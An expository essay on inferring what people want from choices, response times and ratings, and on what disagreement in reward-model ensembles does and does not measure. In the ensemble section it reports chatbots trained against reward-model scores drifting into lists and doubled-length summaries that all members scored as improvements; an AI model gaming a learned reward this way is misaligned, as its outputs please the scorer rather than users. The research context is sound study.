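Preference datasets usually pool answers from many people, often anonymously. Suppose each person compares A and B once, and 73% choose A. Everyone might mildly prefer A and answer noisily. Or 73% of people might always prefer A and 27% always prefer B. Or 46% might always prefer A, while the other 54% have no preference and pick at random, which adds 27 percentage points to A's total.

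In all three cases, a new person's answer has 0.841 bits of uncertainty, but how much of that concerns values varies from none to all of it:

| | Uncertainty that concerns values | Same answer when asked twice | Would pick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 0 bits | 61% | 0% |
| 73% prefer A, 27% prefer B | 0.841 bits | 100% | 0% |
| 46% prefer A, 54% don't mind | 0.301 bits | 73% | 54% |

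One answer per person cannot separate the three explanations, but asking each person twice can separate the first two. A noisy person has a 61% chance of choosing A twice or B twice (0.73² + 0.27²).

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that single anonymous choices reveal only the average preference. Repeated answers from the same person also reveal how much lasting disagreement there is, and a "no preference" option reveals how many people had no preference. A designer needs both additions to recover all three quantities.

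Their test for lasting disagreement compares how often two people disagree with how often one person contradicts themselves. Two different people disagree 39% of the time in every row of the table. In the first row, people contradict themselves just as often, so none of the disagreement is lasting. In the second, they never contradict themselves, so all of it is lasting. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar limit. No method in a broad class, which includes maximum likelihood, can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people without information about who gave which answer.

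A designer should average out the noise in the first row, personalise in the second, and let the assistant ask or hold back in the third. Saravanan and colleagues simulated situations of these three kinds with identical average preferences. Given 512 anonymous choices per question, a rule for picking among the three responses did little better than guessing. Adding a few dozen repeated pairs and a few dozen answers with a "no preference" option made the rule reliable.

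The simulated people satisfied the method's assumptions, but real people may not. The calculation requires that a person's mistakes be independent each time they are asked. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, even if it was a mistake, and the calculation then treats that mistake as a real preference. If someone changes their mind before being asked again, their answers differ and a real preference is counted as noise.

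Many existing datasets have no repeated answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) partly makes up for this with a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. It recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods on synthetic data. But two people with the same background can want different things, and a model that relies on groups could discard that difference as noise.

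People with no preference are also a practical concern. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that rating data include stable preferences, weak preferences that depend on how the rater was asked, and answers that reflect no preference at all. The standard training procedure treats all three alike.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Asking someone the same question repeatedly shows which part of their behaviour is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Someone who misreads "price or time?" may give the same misleading answer every time.

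Suppose a user answers "price" nine times out of ten. They may want the cheapest flight and answer wrongly 10% of the time, or want the fastest and answer wrongly 90% of the time. In both cases, any two answers have an 82% chance of agreeing, and more answers to this question would not distinguish the cases. Most people would dismiss the second explanation because they assume that users usually say what they mean, which they could not have learned from these answers.

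In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit, given a suitable planner.

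For example, a traveller who always books the cheapest flight might:

- want the cheapest flight and act on it;
- want the most expensive flight and always do the opposite of what they want;
- want nothing, and book cheap flights out of habit.

Observing the traveller in more situations does not help when the planner is unknown, because each of the three explanations can be extended to fit whatever the traveller does next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from several environments can reduce ambiguity about a reward function, but the work they cite assumes a particular kind of planner.

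When theories fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to work out the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three explanations above adds only a line or two to that behaviour program, so all three are among the simplest available.

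The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe real human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that the true explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture. They also point out, without relying on the conjecture, that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

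In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the tens. These opposite motives lead to the same action. An observer could normally tell which one she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she plays sensibly for whatever she wants.

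Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring values. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small number of them into the system. Even a weak one can help a lot. If the system assumes that users answer a plain question correctly more than half the time, it can rule out the person who wants the fastest flight but says "price" nine times out of ten. The response models for the ticket desk and for Boutilier's gambles already relied on such assumptions.

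### Varied questions and response times

Once a designer assumes that people tend to choose what they want, varied questions can help with the scale problem. Suppose a user chooses the faster flight 73% of the time when it costs £20 extra. The assistant could then try other prices:

| | Chooses the faster flight half the time at | Value of the time saved | β per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | £40 extra | £40 | 0.05 |
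| Second user | £22 extra | £22 | 0.5 |

At the price where someone chooses either flight equally often, the gap in value is zero, so β makes no difference. How quickly their choices change on either side of that price reveals β. In a 1951 study, Mosteller and Nogee used the same idea to measure the value of money by looking for bets that people accepted about half the time, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe. Rewording a question can also expose a misunderstanding. Someone who answers "price" both to "which matters more?" and to "which would you give up?" has probably misread one of the questions.

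The calculation assumes that β is the same at every price, but some comparisons are harder than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows that choices between pairs of options alone cannot uniquely identify how difficult each comparison is. Few users would answer enough questions for an assistant to estimate their β, so it would probably have to start with an estimate based on other people.

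Response times provide more information without another question. People usually answer faster when one option is much better than the other. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, a person accumulates evidence that drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the gap in value, with random fluctuations along the way. They answer when the evidence for either option reaches a boundary b. Careful people have a high boundary. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so this is the logistic model with β equal to 2b. The average time to answer is:

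**average time = (b ÷ v) × (P(A) − P(B))**

A careful person with a weak preference (b = 2, v = 0.25) and a careless person with a strong one (b = 0.5, v = 1) both choose A 73% of the time. Their average times are 3.7 and 0.23 on the model's scale, so the careful person takes 16 times as long. Choices and times together therefore separate b from v, provided the random fluctuations are equally large for everyone.

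Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a test that assumes no particular shape for the noise, only that a bigger gap in value at the moment of choice produces a faster answer. A researcher has someone choose between A and B many times and sorts the answers from fastest to slowest. If A is never behind B in the running count, the person values A at least as much as B. The person who usually found A better by 1 point but sometimes found B better by 5 would fail the test, since their quickest answers would all be B.

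In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved that a population's average preference can be recovered from pooled choices and response times, even if each anonymous person answers only once. On real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, their method did as well as one given the boundary in advance, while a method that used only choices remained biased however much data it had. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that a model cannot reliably adapt to a new person's values from choices alone, but can when it is also given response times.

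Both methods assume that all users have the same boundary, meaning they are equally careful, so they don't show which users are careless. Response times also include time spent reading or distracted, which could be a serious problem when someone is comparing two long chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

Models that use response times still depend on the normative assumption that people pick whichever option seems better at the time. A traveller who always did the opposite of what they wanted could make exactly the same choices, at the same speed, as a traveller with opposite preferences who followed them.

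### What a wrong response model does to inferred values

Every response model is somewhat wrong, so the size of the resulting error matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated inference from several kinds of irrational behaviour and found that using the wrong model of the irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because they don't notice a much larger one further away. An algorithm that expects only random mistakes infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

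*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the response model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. For any assumed model with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the algorithm gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

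They also proved a more encouraging result, which assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the person's values, curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Roughly, this means that each action is evidence for one region of values. Under this assumption, the expected error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the response model, so improving the model lowers that limit.

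Hong and colleagues tested this with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the algorithm had to infer where the player was trying to land. They recorded ten people and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect flying made the largest errors, and the errors shrank as its response model became more like the imitation model. The researchers measured these errors using the imitation model in place of real players, so the test left out any human behaviour the model had failed to capture.

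Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They prove that if an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or what each action leads to, the reward function it infers can be almost unrelated to the true one. A traveller who books a cheap flight six months ahead, despite a gruelling connection, may not mind connections, or may not care much about anything six months away.

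Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function best fits the data, and for not showing that their condition on behaviour normally holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. The two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong across all possible reward functions, while Hong and colleagues describe what happens under favourable conditions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a shorter list of possible values might avoid some of the worst cases. An assistant choosing only between "cheapest" and "fastest" has such a list, but it will be wrong about every user who wants something else.

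A common error is to misjudge whether users are trying to teach the assistant. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that sees someone walk on the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the person is just going somewhere, the robot has learned only a little. If they are teaching, it can conclude that walking on the grass is not allowed, just as the robot in the block-building example ruled out shape B. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that the grass is off limits, with hardly any evidence.

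Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share a goal, wrongly expecting the person to teach is never safer than wrongly taking their behaviour literally. When the person is not teaching, a robot that takes their behaviour literally responds as well as possible, so a robot that expects teaching cannot do better. If the person starts teaching in a way that helps the literal robot, the result can only improve. The literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching does with someone who is not teaching.

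They checked this with recorded routes from 60 people, who had crossed a grid where some colours of tile lost them points. Half knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot that expected teaching did worst with the people who were not teaching. It even did slightly worse than the literal robot with the people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. About 30% of the people asked to teach behaved more like people who were just crossing the grid, which explained only part of the problem.

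This counts against relying on users to choose informative actions, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot did. But the experiment used routes on a grid, and people may well teach more consistently when they can use words.

Milli and Dragan also found that a response model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at inferring values. Their numerical example translates easily to flights. Suppose nine users reply to "price or time?" as follows:

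| | "Price" | "Either is fine" | "Time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three users who want the cheapest flight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six users who want the fastest flight | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One response model matches these frequencies exactly. It gives "either is fine" a probability of one third for both groups, so an assistant that starts with a belief of 0.5 in "fastest" stays there after that reply. Another model wrongly sets this probability at two thirds for people who want the fastest flight. It predicts the replies less well, but after "either is fine" it moves the belief in "fastest" to two thirds, which is correct because two of the three people who gave that reply wanted the fastest flight.

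The second model does better because its mistake happens to cancel another one, the assistant's starting probability of 0.5 when two thirds of these users wanted the fastest flight. A designer who checked only how well each model predicted replies would choose the first model. To find out which model infers values better, the designer would need some users whose wishes were already known.

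## What does disagreement in a reward-model ensemble measure?

Many chatbot developers train a reward model on comparisons from many people rather than inferring each user's values separately. Some train several reward models and treat the disagreement between them as uncertainty. This disagreement is an estimate, often a poor one, of how well the data determine a single scoring function for everyone. It does not measure how much an assistant has left to learn about its user.

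### How developers build an ensemble

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number, the score. They then train it on comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt x, the response a rater preferred (y⁺) and the response the rater rejected (y⁻). Under the logistic choice model, the probability of that choice is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of:

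**loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))**

The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.11 if the preferred response scores 2.2 points higher, and 2.3 if it scores 2.2 points lower.

An ensemble consists of several models trained this way, with something varied between them:

- random seeds, which set the new layer's starting weights;
- bootstrapped data, meaning a different random sample of the comparisons for each model;
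- heads, which are small networks that share one language model;
- adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model's own layers.

Gleave and Irving (2022) used the first two in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. For each model, they gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each model learned from a different half of the data. Some developers instead keep a single model and switch off random parts of it on each run, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

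With K members, whose scores for a response are r₁ to r_K and average r̄, the spread is the standard deviation:

**u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² ÷ (K − 1) )**

Five members that score a response 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.16.

The formula can give a very large spread even when members' predictions are identical, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores. For example, one member could score a pair of responses 3 and 1 while another scores them 103 and 101. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls every member's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook the problem.

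### One scoring function for everyone

*RewardUQ* assumes that a single fixed reward function underlies all the comparisons, and that the only randomness is in how raters choose between two responses. Under this assumption, uncertainty about the reward function comes only from having too few comparisons, so the ensemble's spread estimates the error in one function fitted to pooled preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters want different things, the function a reward model learns from unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

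Suppose half of the raters want the cheapest flight and half want the fastest, and they compare booking either flight with showing both. Each rater likely prefers their own flight, then seeing both, then the other flight. Every pair of options splits the raters evenly, so the reward model gives all three the same score. Suppose also that showing both is worth 6 points on average, while booking either flight is worth 5. Comparisons record which option people prefer but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. With unlimited data, the models in an ensemble would all give the three options equal scores, so they would agree perfectly but fail to identify showing both as the best option.

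Real reward models also tend to match average human ratings less closely when people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.33 between reward-model scores and average human ratings across all responses. The paper then used one measure of disagreement to select four subsets of responses on which raters disagreed most. The correlation was lower in three of these subsets, and close to zero in one of them.

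### Two groups with opposite wishes

Now take only the two bookings, with raters who are still evenly split and completely firm. If a share p of them choose the cheapest flight, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = p, where the gap is the cheapest flight's score minus the fastest flight's. At p = 0.5 the best gap is zero, so every member of the ensemble learns a tie. Members that learn from different halves of n comparisons will still differ slightly, with a standard deviation of about 2 ÷ √n in the gap, provided that no other comparisons affect it:

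| Comparisons of the two bookings | Spread of the gap | Value uncertainty about a new user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1 bit |

With 10,000 comparisons the members practically agree, but a new user has a definite preference between the two flights that the assistant still cannot predict. A million more comparisons from other people would not change that. The assistant could settle it by asking the user whether price or time matters more, provided the answer is reliable. A designer who looks only at the members' agreement might therefore wrongly conclude that there is nothing left to learn.

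A reward model can take account of wishes that users state. If the user mentions a tight budget in the prompt, raters will mostly favour the cheapest flight, and the ensemble members will agree on a large gap between the flights' scores instead of a tie. Their spread is small in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a user whose wishes are clear from one whose wishes are unknown.

The spread can also be large when there is no uncertainty about the user. Someone who asks in Japanese for the cheapest flight has said exactly what they want, but ensemble members trained mostly on English comparisons may give the assistant's answer very different scores.

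Looking at the scores as well as their spread does not solve the problem, because an even split among anonymous raters has the same three possible explanations as the 73% vote. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two of these explanations call for different actions, any test that uses only the anonymous choices will be wrong at least half the time when one of the two is true. This limit applies to an ensemble of any size, because its members all learn from the same choices.

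### No forecast of the next turn

The difference between a reward model's scores for two responses predicts which one a rater would pick after reading both. It doesn't give the probability that the user will reply "thanks", reply "price" or not reply at all, so neither the scores nor their spread across the ensemble measures uncertainty about how the user will react.

In the earlier example of the user whose cheap fare has sold out, every member of the ensemble might give a high score to a reply that breaks the news plainly and offers a fare on Thursday, since raters tend to like honest and useful answers. The members would agree almost perfectly, but it would still be uncertain whether the user would accept, swear or give up. With the user who always says "thanks", the members might disagree about how good a booking is even though the reaction is certain.

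An interface that shows two responses and asks the user to pick one is an exception. The user's next move is then the pick, and σ(gap) forecasts it for a user who resembles the raters. With the two opposite groups, the forecast is 0.5, which correctly gives 1 bit of uncertainty about the reaction. But each ensemble member makes the same forecast, so their disagreement is still close to zero. A designer who treated the members as the possible hypotheses, as in BALD, would classify the whole bit as noise, although all of it concerns the user's values.

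### How well ensembles measure their own target

An ensemble could still serve its purpose of showing where the pooled scores are unreliable, but an early test was discouraging. Gleave and Irving trained reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters to judge summaries. As ground truth, they used the probabilities from one model trained on all the human comparisons. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of the labels, and checked whether the members disagreed most where their predictions were furthest from the ground truth.

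The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in the error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated on human comparisons, meaning that summaries with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. The averaged predictions therefore showed roughly how often the ensemble would be wrong, but disagreement did little to identify which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

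Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

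Ensembles with varied pretraining also performed better. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary from the same system. The pick scored higher 90% of the time when the five models had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% on average when a single reward model made the pick.

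Even so, the members shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After a chatbot was trained against the ensemble's scores, about half of its answers were lists, and training against three of the five members individually had the same effect. Summaries doubled in length when the training target was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Each time, the members all scored the change as an improvement, so the spread in their scores did not reveal the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that their members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a response is unlike anything in the training data.

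*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members to a reward-model ensemble averages away their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

*RewardUQ* tested newer and larger models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. It compared four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads;
- an ensemble of eight adapters;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random patterns;
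- a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of its own uncertainty.

Each method gives every response an interval, which is its average score plus or minus a multiple of the spread. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. For example, scores of 2.0 and 1.2 give a confident prediction if each interval extends 0.3 on either side, but not if it extends 0.5.

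The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in a ranking score. Here w is the share of all predictions that are right, C is the share that are confident and right, and M is the share that are confident mistakes:

**ranking score = C ÷ (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − M ÷ ((1 − w) + 0.2w)**

Suppose an ensemble gets 80 of 100 predictions right and is confident about 40 of those and 5 of the 20 mistakes. Its ranking score is 0.34. If it were confident about 10 of the mistakes instead, it would be confident about half of the correct predictions and half of the mistakes. Its confidence would then be unrelated to whether it was right, but it would still score 0.20. A good ranking score therefore partly reflects accuracy, a trade-off that *RewardUQ* acknowledges.

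The Bayesian head led in most settings but fell behind the 20 small heads on one of three training datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered most. Both methods leave the language model unchanged, and they did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Larger models tended to be more overconfident.

In two models that *RewardUQ* examined closely, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the error in the bounds was below 0.01. The bounds count as wrong only when the true frequency falls outside them, so even an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The test set, RewardBench, marks one response in each pair as correct, so good results on it show that an ensemble can judge general quality, but not that its intervals are informative about a particular user.

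Disagreement in an ensemble does not show what caused it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on the same comparisons, found that they scored the same responses differently, and took this as evidence that they had learned meaningfully different preferences. The heads' random starting weights could also have contributed to the disagreement.

### When the spread comes from the training procedure

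Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement can vanish while real uncertainty remains. The proof uses the earlier example of a hidden bit, which a label from the second place reveals but data from the first place never do. In a noisy version, where labels from the second place are wrong 10% of the time, the mathematics is the same as in the flight example at e = 0.1. The hidden bit corresponds to what the user wants, and the label corresponds to the answer to "price or time?". Of the uncertainty about the next label, 0.531 bits concern the hidden bit.

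Several networks then learn from many copies of this problem, each with its own hidden bit. In each copy, a network sees data from the first place and predicts a label at the second. If an ensemble represented the uncertainty faithfully, half its members would give a label of 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half would give it 0.1. Their disagreement would be 0.531 bits.

But training moves each network separately toward its best prediction, which is 0.5, so the disagreement between them falls to zero. Young proves this for ensembles of any size, provided that training reliably finds the best prediction. In an experiment with eight small networks, the disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, while the true figure stayed at 0.531 bits.

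Young does not apply this result to reward models, but the parallel with the two groups of travellers is close. Each user is a new copy of the problem, with their own hidden bit. Collecting more comparisons from other people is like collecting more data from the first place, and asking the current user is like getting a label from the second. The members of a reward-model ensemble all learn to predict a tie for the same reason that Young's networks all learn to predict 0.5.

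The parallel isn't perfect, because other people's choices can sometimes be evidence of what this user wants. If travellers who book months ahead usually want the cheapest flight, and this user is booking months ahead, then this user probably wants the cheapest flight too. Young also analyses data that are only occasionally informative. If one observation in a hundred comes from the second place, with the same 10% error rate, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average after 78 observations. An assistant that relies on users revealing their wishes by chance could therefore take a long time to learn them.

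Disagreement can also be too large. Suppose each reward model in an ensemble has two weights, one for money saved and one for time saved, and the only training example concerns money. Training sets the first weight but leaves the second at its random starting value. On a question about time, the models therefore disagree exactly as much as their starting weights do. Doubling the scale of those starting weights would double the disagreement without changing how much is known about what users want.

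Young derives a formula for linear models that have more weights than data points and fit the data exactly:

**ensemble variance = α² × ‖Px‖²**

The ensemble's variance on question x is α² × ‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and ‖Px‖ is the size of the part of x that the training data do not cover. If the true weights vary with scale τ, the correct variance is τ² × ‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α ÷ τ)² times the correct value. Simulated ensembles matched the formula for the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9%.

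The ensemble gives the correct variance if α equals τ. According to earlier work that Young cites, ensembles can represent uncertainty properly if their starting weights come from the right prior distribution and training keeps them anchored to it. *RewardUQ* has an optional loss term that holds the heads near their starting weights to keep them diverse. Developers choose the strength of this term and the size of the starting weights, so they partly determine how much the heads disagree.

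Practical ensembles fall between Young's two extremes, and Young did not test any reward models. Gleave and Irving found weak but positive correlations, so the spread carries some information about error.

### Models that output a distribution

Some reward models output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed theirs to detect hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who the rater is. They state that the distribution does not represent uncertainty from limited data. It can stay wide even with unlimited comparisons, whereas an ensemble's spread would normally shrink.

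Comparisons with other responses make it possible to infer such a distribution. Suppose half of raters value a response at 10 and half at 0. It wins half the time against a response that everyone values at 2, and half the time against one that everyone values at 8. No single score can fit both results, because everyone prefers the response valued at 8 to the one valued at 2. A distribution with half its weight at 0 and half at 10 fits both exactly.

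Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. They trained models on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data did not show which criterion applied to each comparison. For the model that outputs a mean and a variance, r² was 0.53 on the combined data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

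The hidden context that the method detected was therefore the raters' instructions, not their values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random errors of judgement as hidden context, so a wide distribution may mean that people want different things or that each person answers inconsistently. The model draws the scores of two responses independently, so it can represent that half of people love the cheapest flight and half love the fastest, but not that the two halves are different people.

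Models with a mean and a variance also have the scale problem that affects β. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two rough labels for each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 4 and 6. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 5 but the standard deviation is 3.9. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the resulting spread may not match real differences between people.

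*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combines three reward models in an ensemble. Each model outputs a distribution, given by a mean and a standard deviation, for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Their best single model scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.0 for a version without the distributions. They call the variance aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models epistemic uncertainty. But they want the variance to cover differences between people as well as one person's changes of mood, so uncertainty about what a user wants would count as aleatoric, as it does for Hou and colleagues.

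Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, measure uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. The uncertainty peaked when they reversed about half of the training labels, as if two equal groups had opposite preferences. It was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. A high value therefore does not show whether people disagree or the material is unfamiliar to the model. The overlap would also be high if everyone found all the responses equally good.

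An ensemble can represent differences between people if developers train it to. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models together so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of raters who prefer it. With the two opposite groups, four models would favour the cheapest flight and four the fastest, which is the largest possible disagreement. On real data, the eight models matched the raters' votes better than any single model that always picks one winner could, and their rankings clearly differed. But because the method fits vote shares, the models would also split four-four if the raters had chosen by tossing coins.

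*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that its models output distributions with several peaks more often for responses on which human raters strongly disagree.

### Models of one user

A distribution over raters could give an assistant its starting belief about a new user, but it can't show which raters the user resembles. User-conditioned reward models are meant to infer this from an extra input, such as the user's earlier choices or a written summary of them. If a user has repeatedly picked cheap flights, the model gives the cheapest flight a higher score for that user, even if the raters as a whole were evenly split.

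*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates such models on three benchmarks. The models are given pairs of responses that a user has already compared, and they predict the user's next choice. All the users are artificial. On one benchmark, each user is a different combination of existing reward models, so researchers already know the users' preferences, but real people are probably less consistent.

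General-purpose models often misjudge individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best one, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Larger models were not reliably better, although newer ones may be. An oracle included for comparison was almost always right, so the questions were answerable. Models that saw no user profile still beat chance, probably because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want.

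Even a user-conditioned model can fail to show its uncertainty if it outputs a single score. For a new user with no record, the best it can return is the pooled tie. It also returns a tie for a user whose record shows that they don't mind which flight they get. To tell these two users apart, the model would have to output a distribution over what the user might want and update it after each reply, as the POMDP systems do.

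## How well can systems predict a user's next move?

A user simulator is a program that plays the user's side of a conversation. If it is given the user's goal, it works as a response model, and researchers can compare its replies with what real people said. Current simulators write plausible messages, but they are too cooperative, vary too little and predict individuals poorly.

### What goes in and what comes out

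Dialogue researchers wrote the first user simulators by hand. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes these programs as having a user goal and an agenda of pending actions, and using rules to pick the next action. Like the user action model at the ticket desk, they worked with actions such as "give the destination".

Most researchers now prompt a language model to play the user. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained an assistant to ask questions by having GPT-4o, which knew the user's full intent, answer them. The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents with a simulated customer that is given a written instruction. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that this customer stops only once the goal is met, so it can never decide against booking a flight, for example.

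Language models learn to be thorough and clear, which users often aren't. Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted. The summaries are deliberately vague, because a model given a full specification just repeats it. UserLM-8b learned to produce each user message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to output an end marker where the user had stopped.

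| | Input | Output | Knows the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written simulator | Goal, agenda, system's last move | An action | Yes |
| Prompted language model | Instructions, conversation so far | A message, sometimes a signal to stop | Usually |
| UserLM-8b | Short summary of the goal, conversation so far | A message or an end marker | In outline |

Naous and colleagues also ran UserLM-8b without the summary. Comparing the results with and without it gives a rough estimate of how much uncertainty about a user's words comes from not knowing the goal. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict as the next token (a word or piece of a word). On PRISM, a separate set of conversations, the summary lowered perplexity from 14.9 to 7.4, or from 3.9 to 2.9 bits per token. Knowing the goal therefore removes about 1 bit of uncertainty per token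 and leaves 2.9. On WildChat, it removes only 0.4 bits.

These figures are approximate. GPT-4o read the whole conversation before summarising it, so the summary may reveal some of the user's words. The prediction model was also trained with summaries, so without one it may do worse than a model trained without them.

### Real people in agent benchmarks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks in place of the benchmark's simulator. They compared these conversations with ones between 31 simulators and the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite three times as often. People were more likely to complain, and GPT-4o was more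 likely to suggest trying something else.

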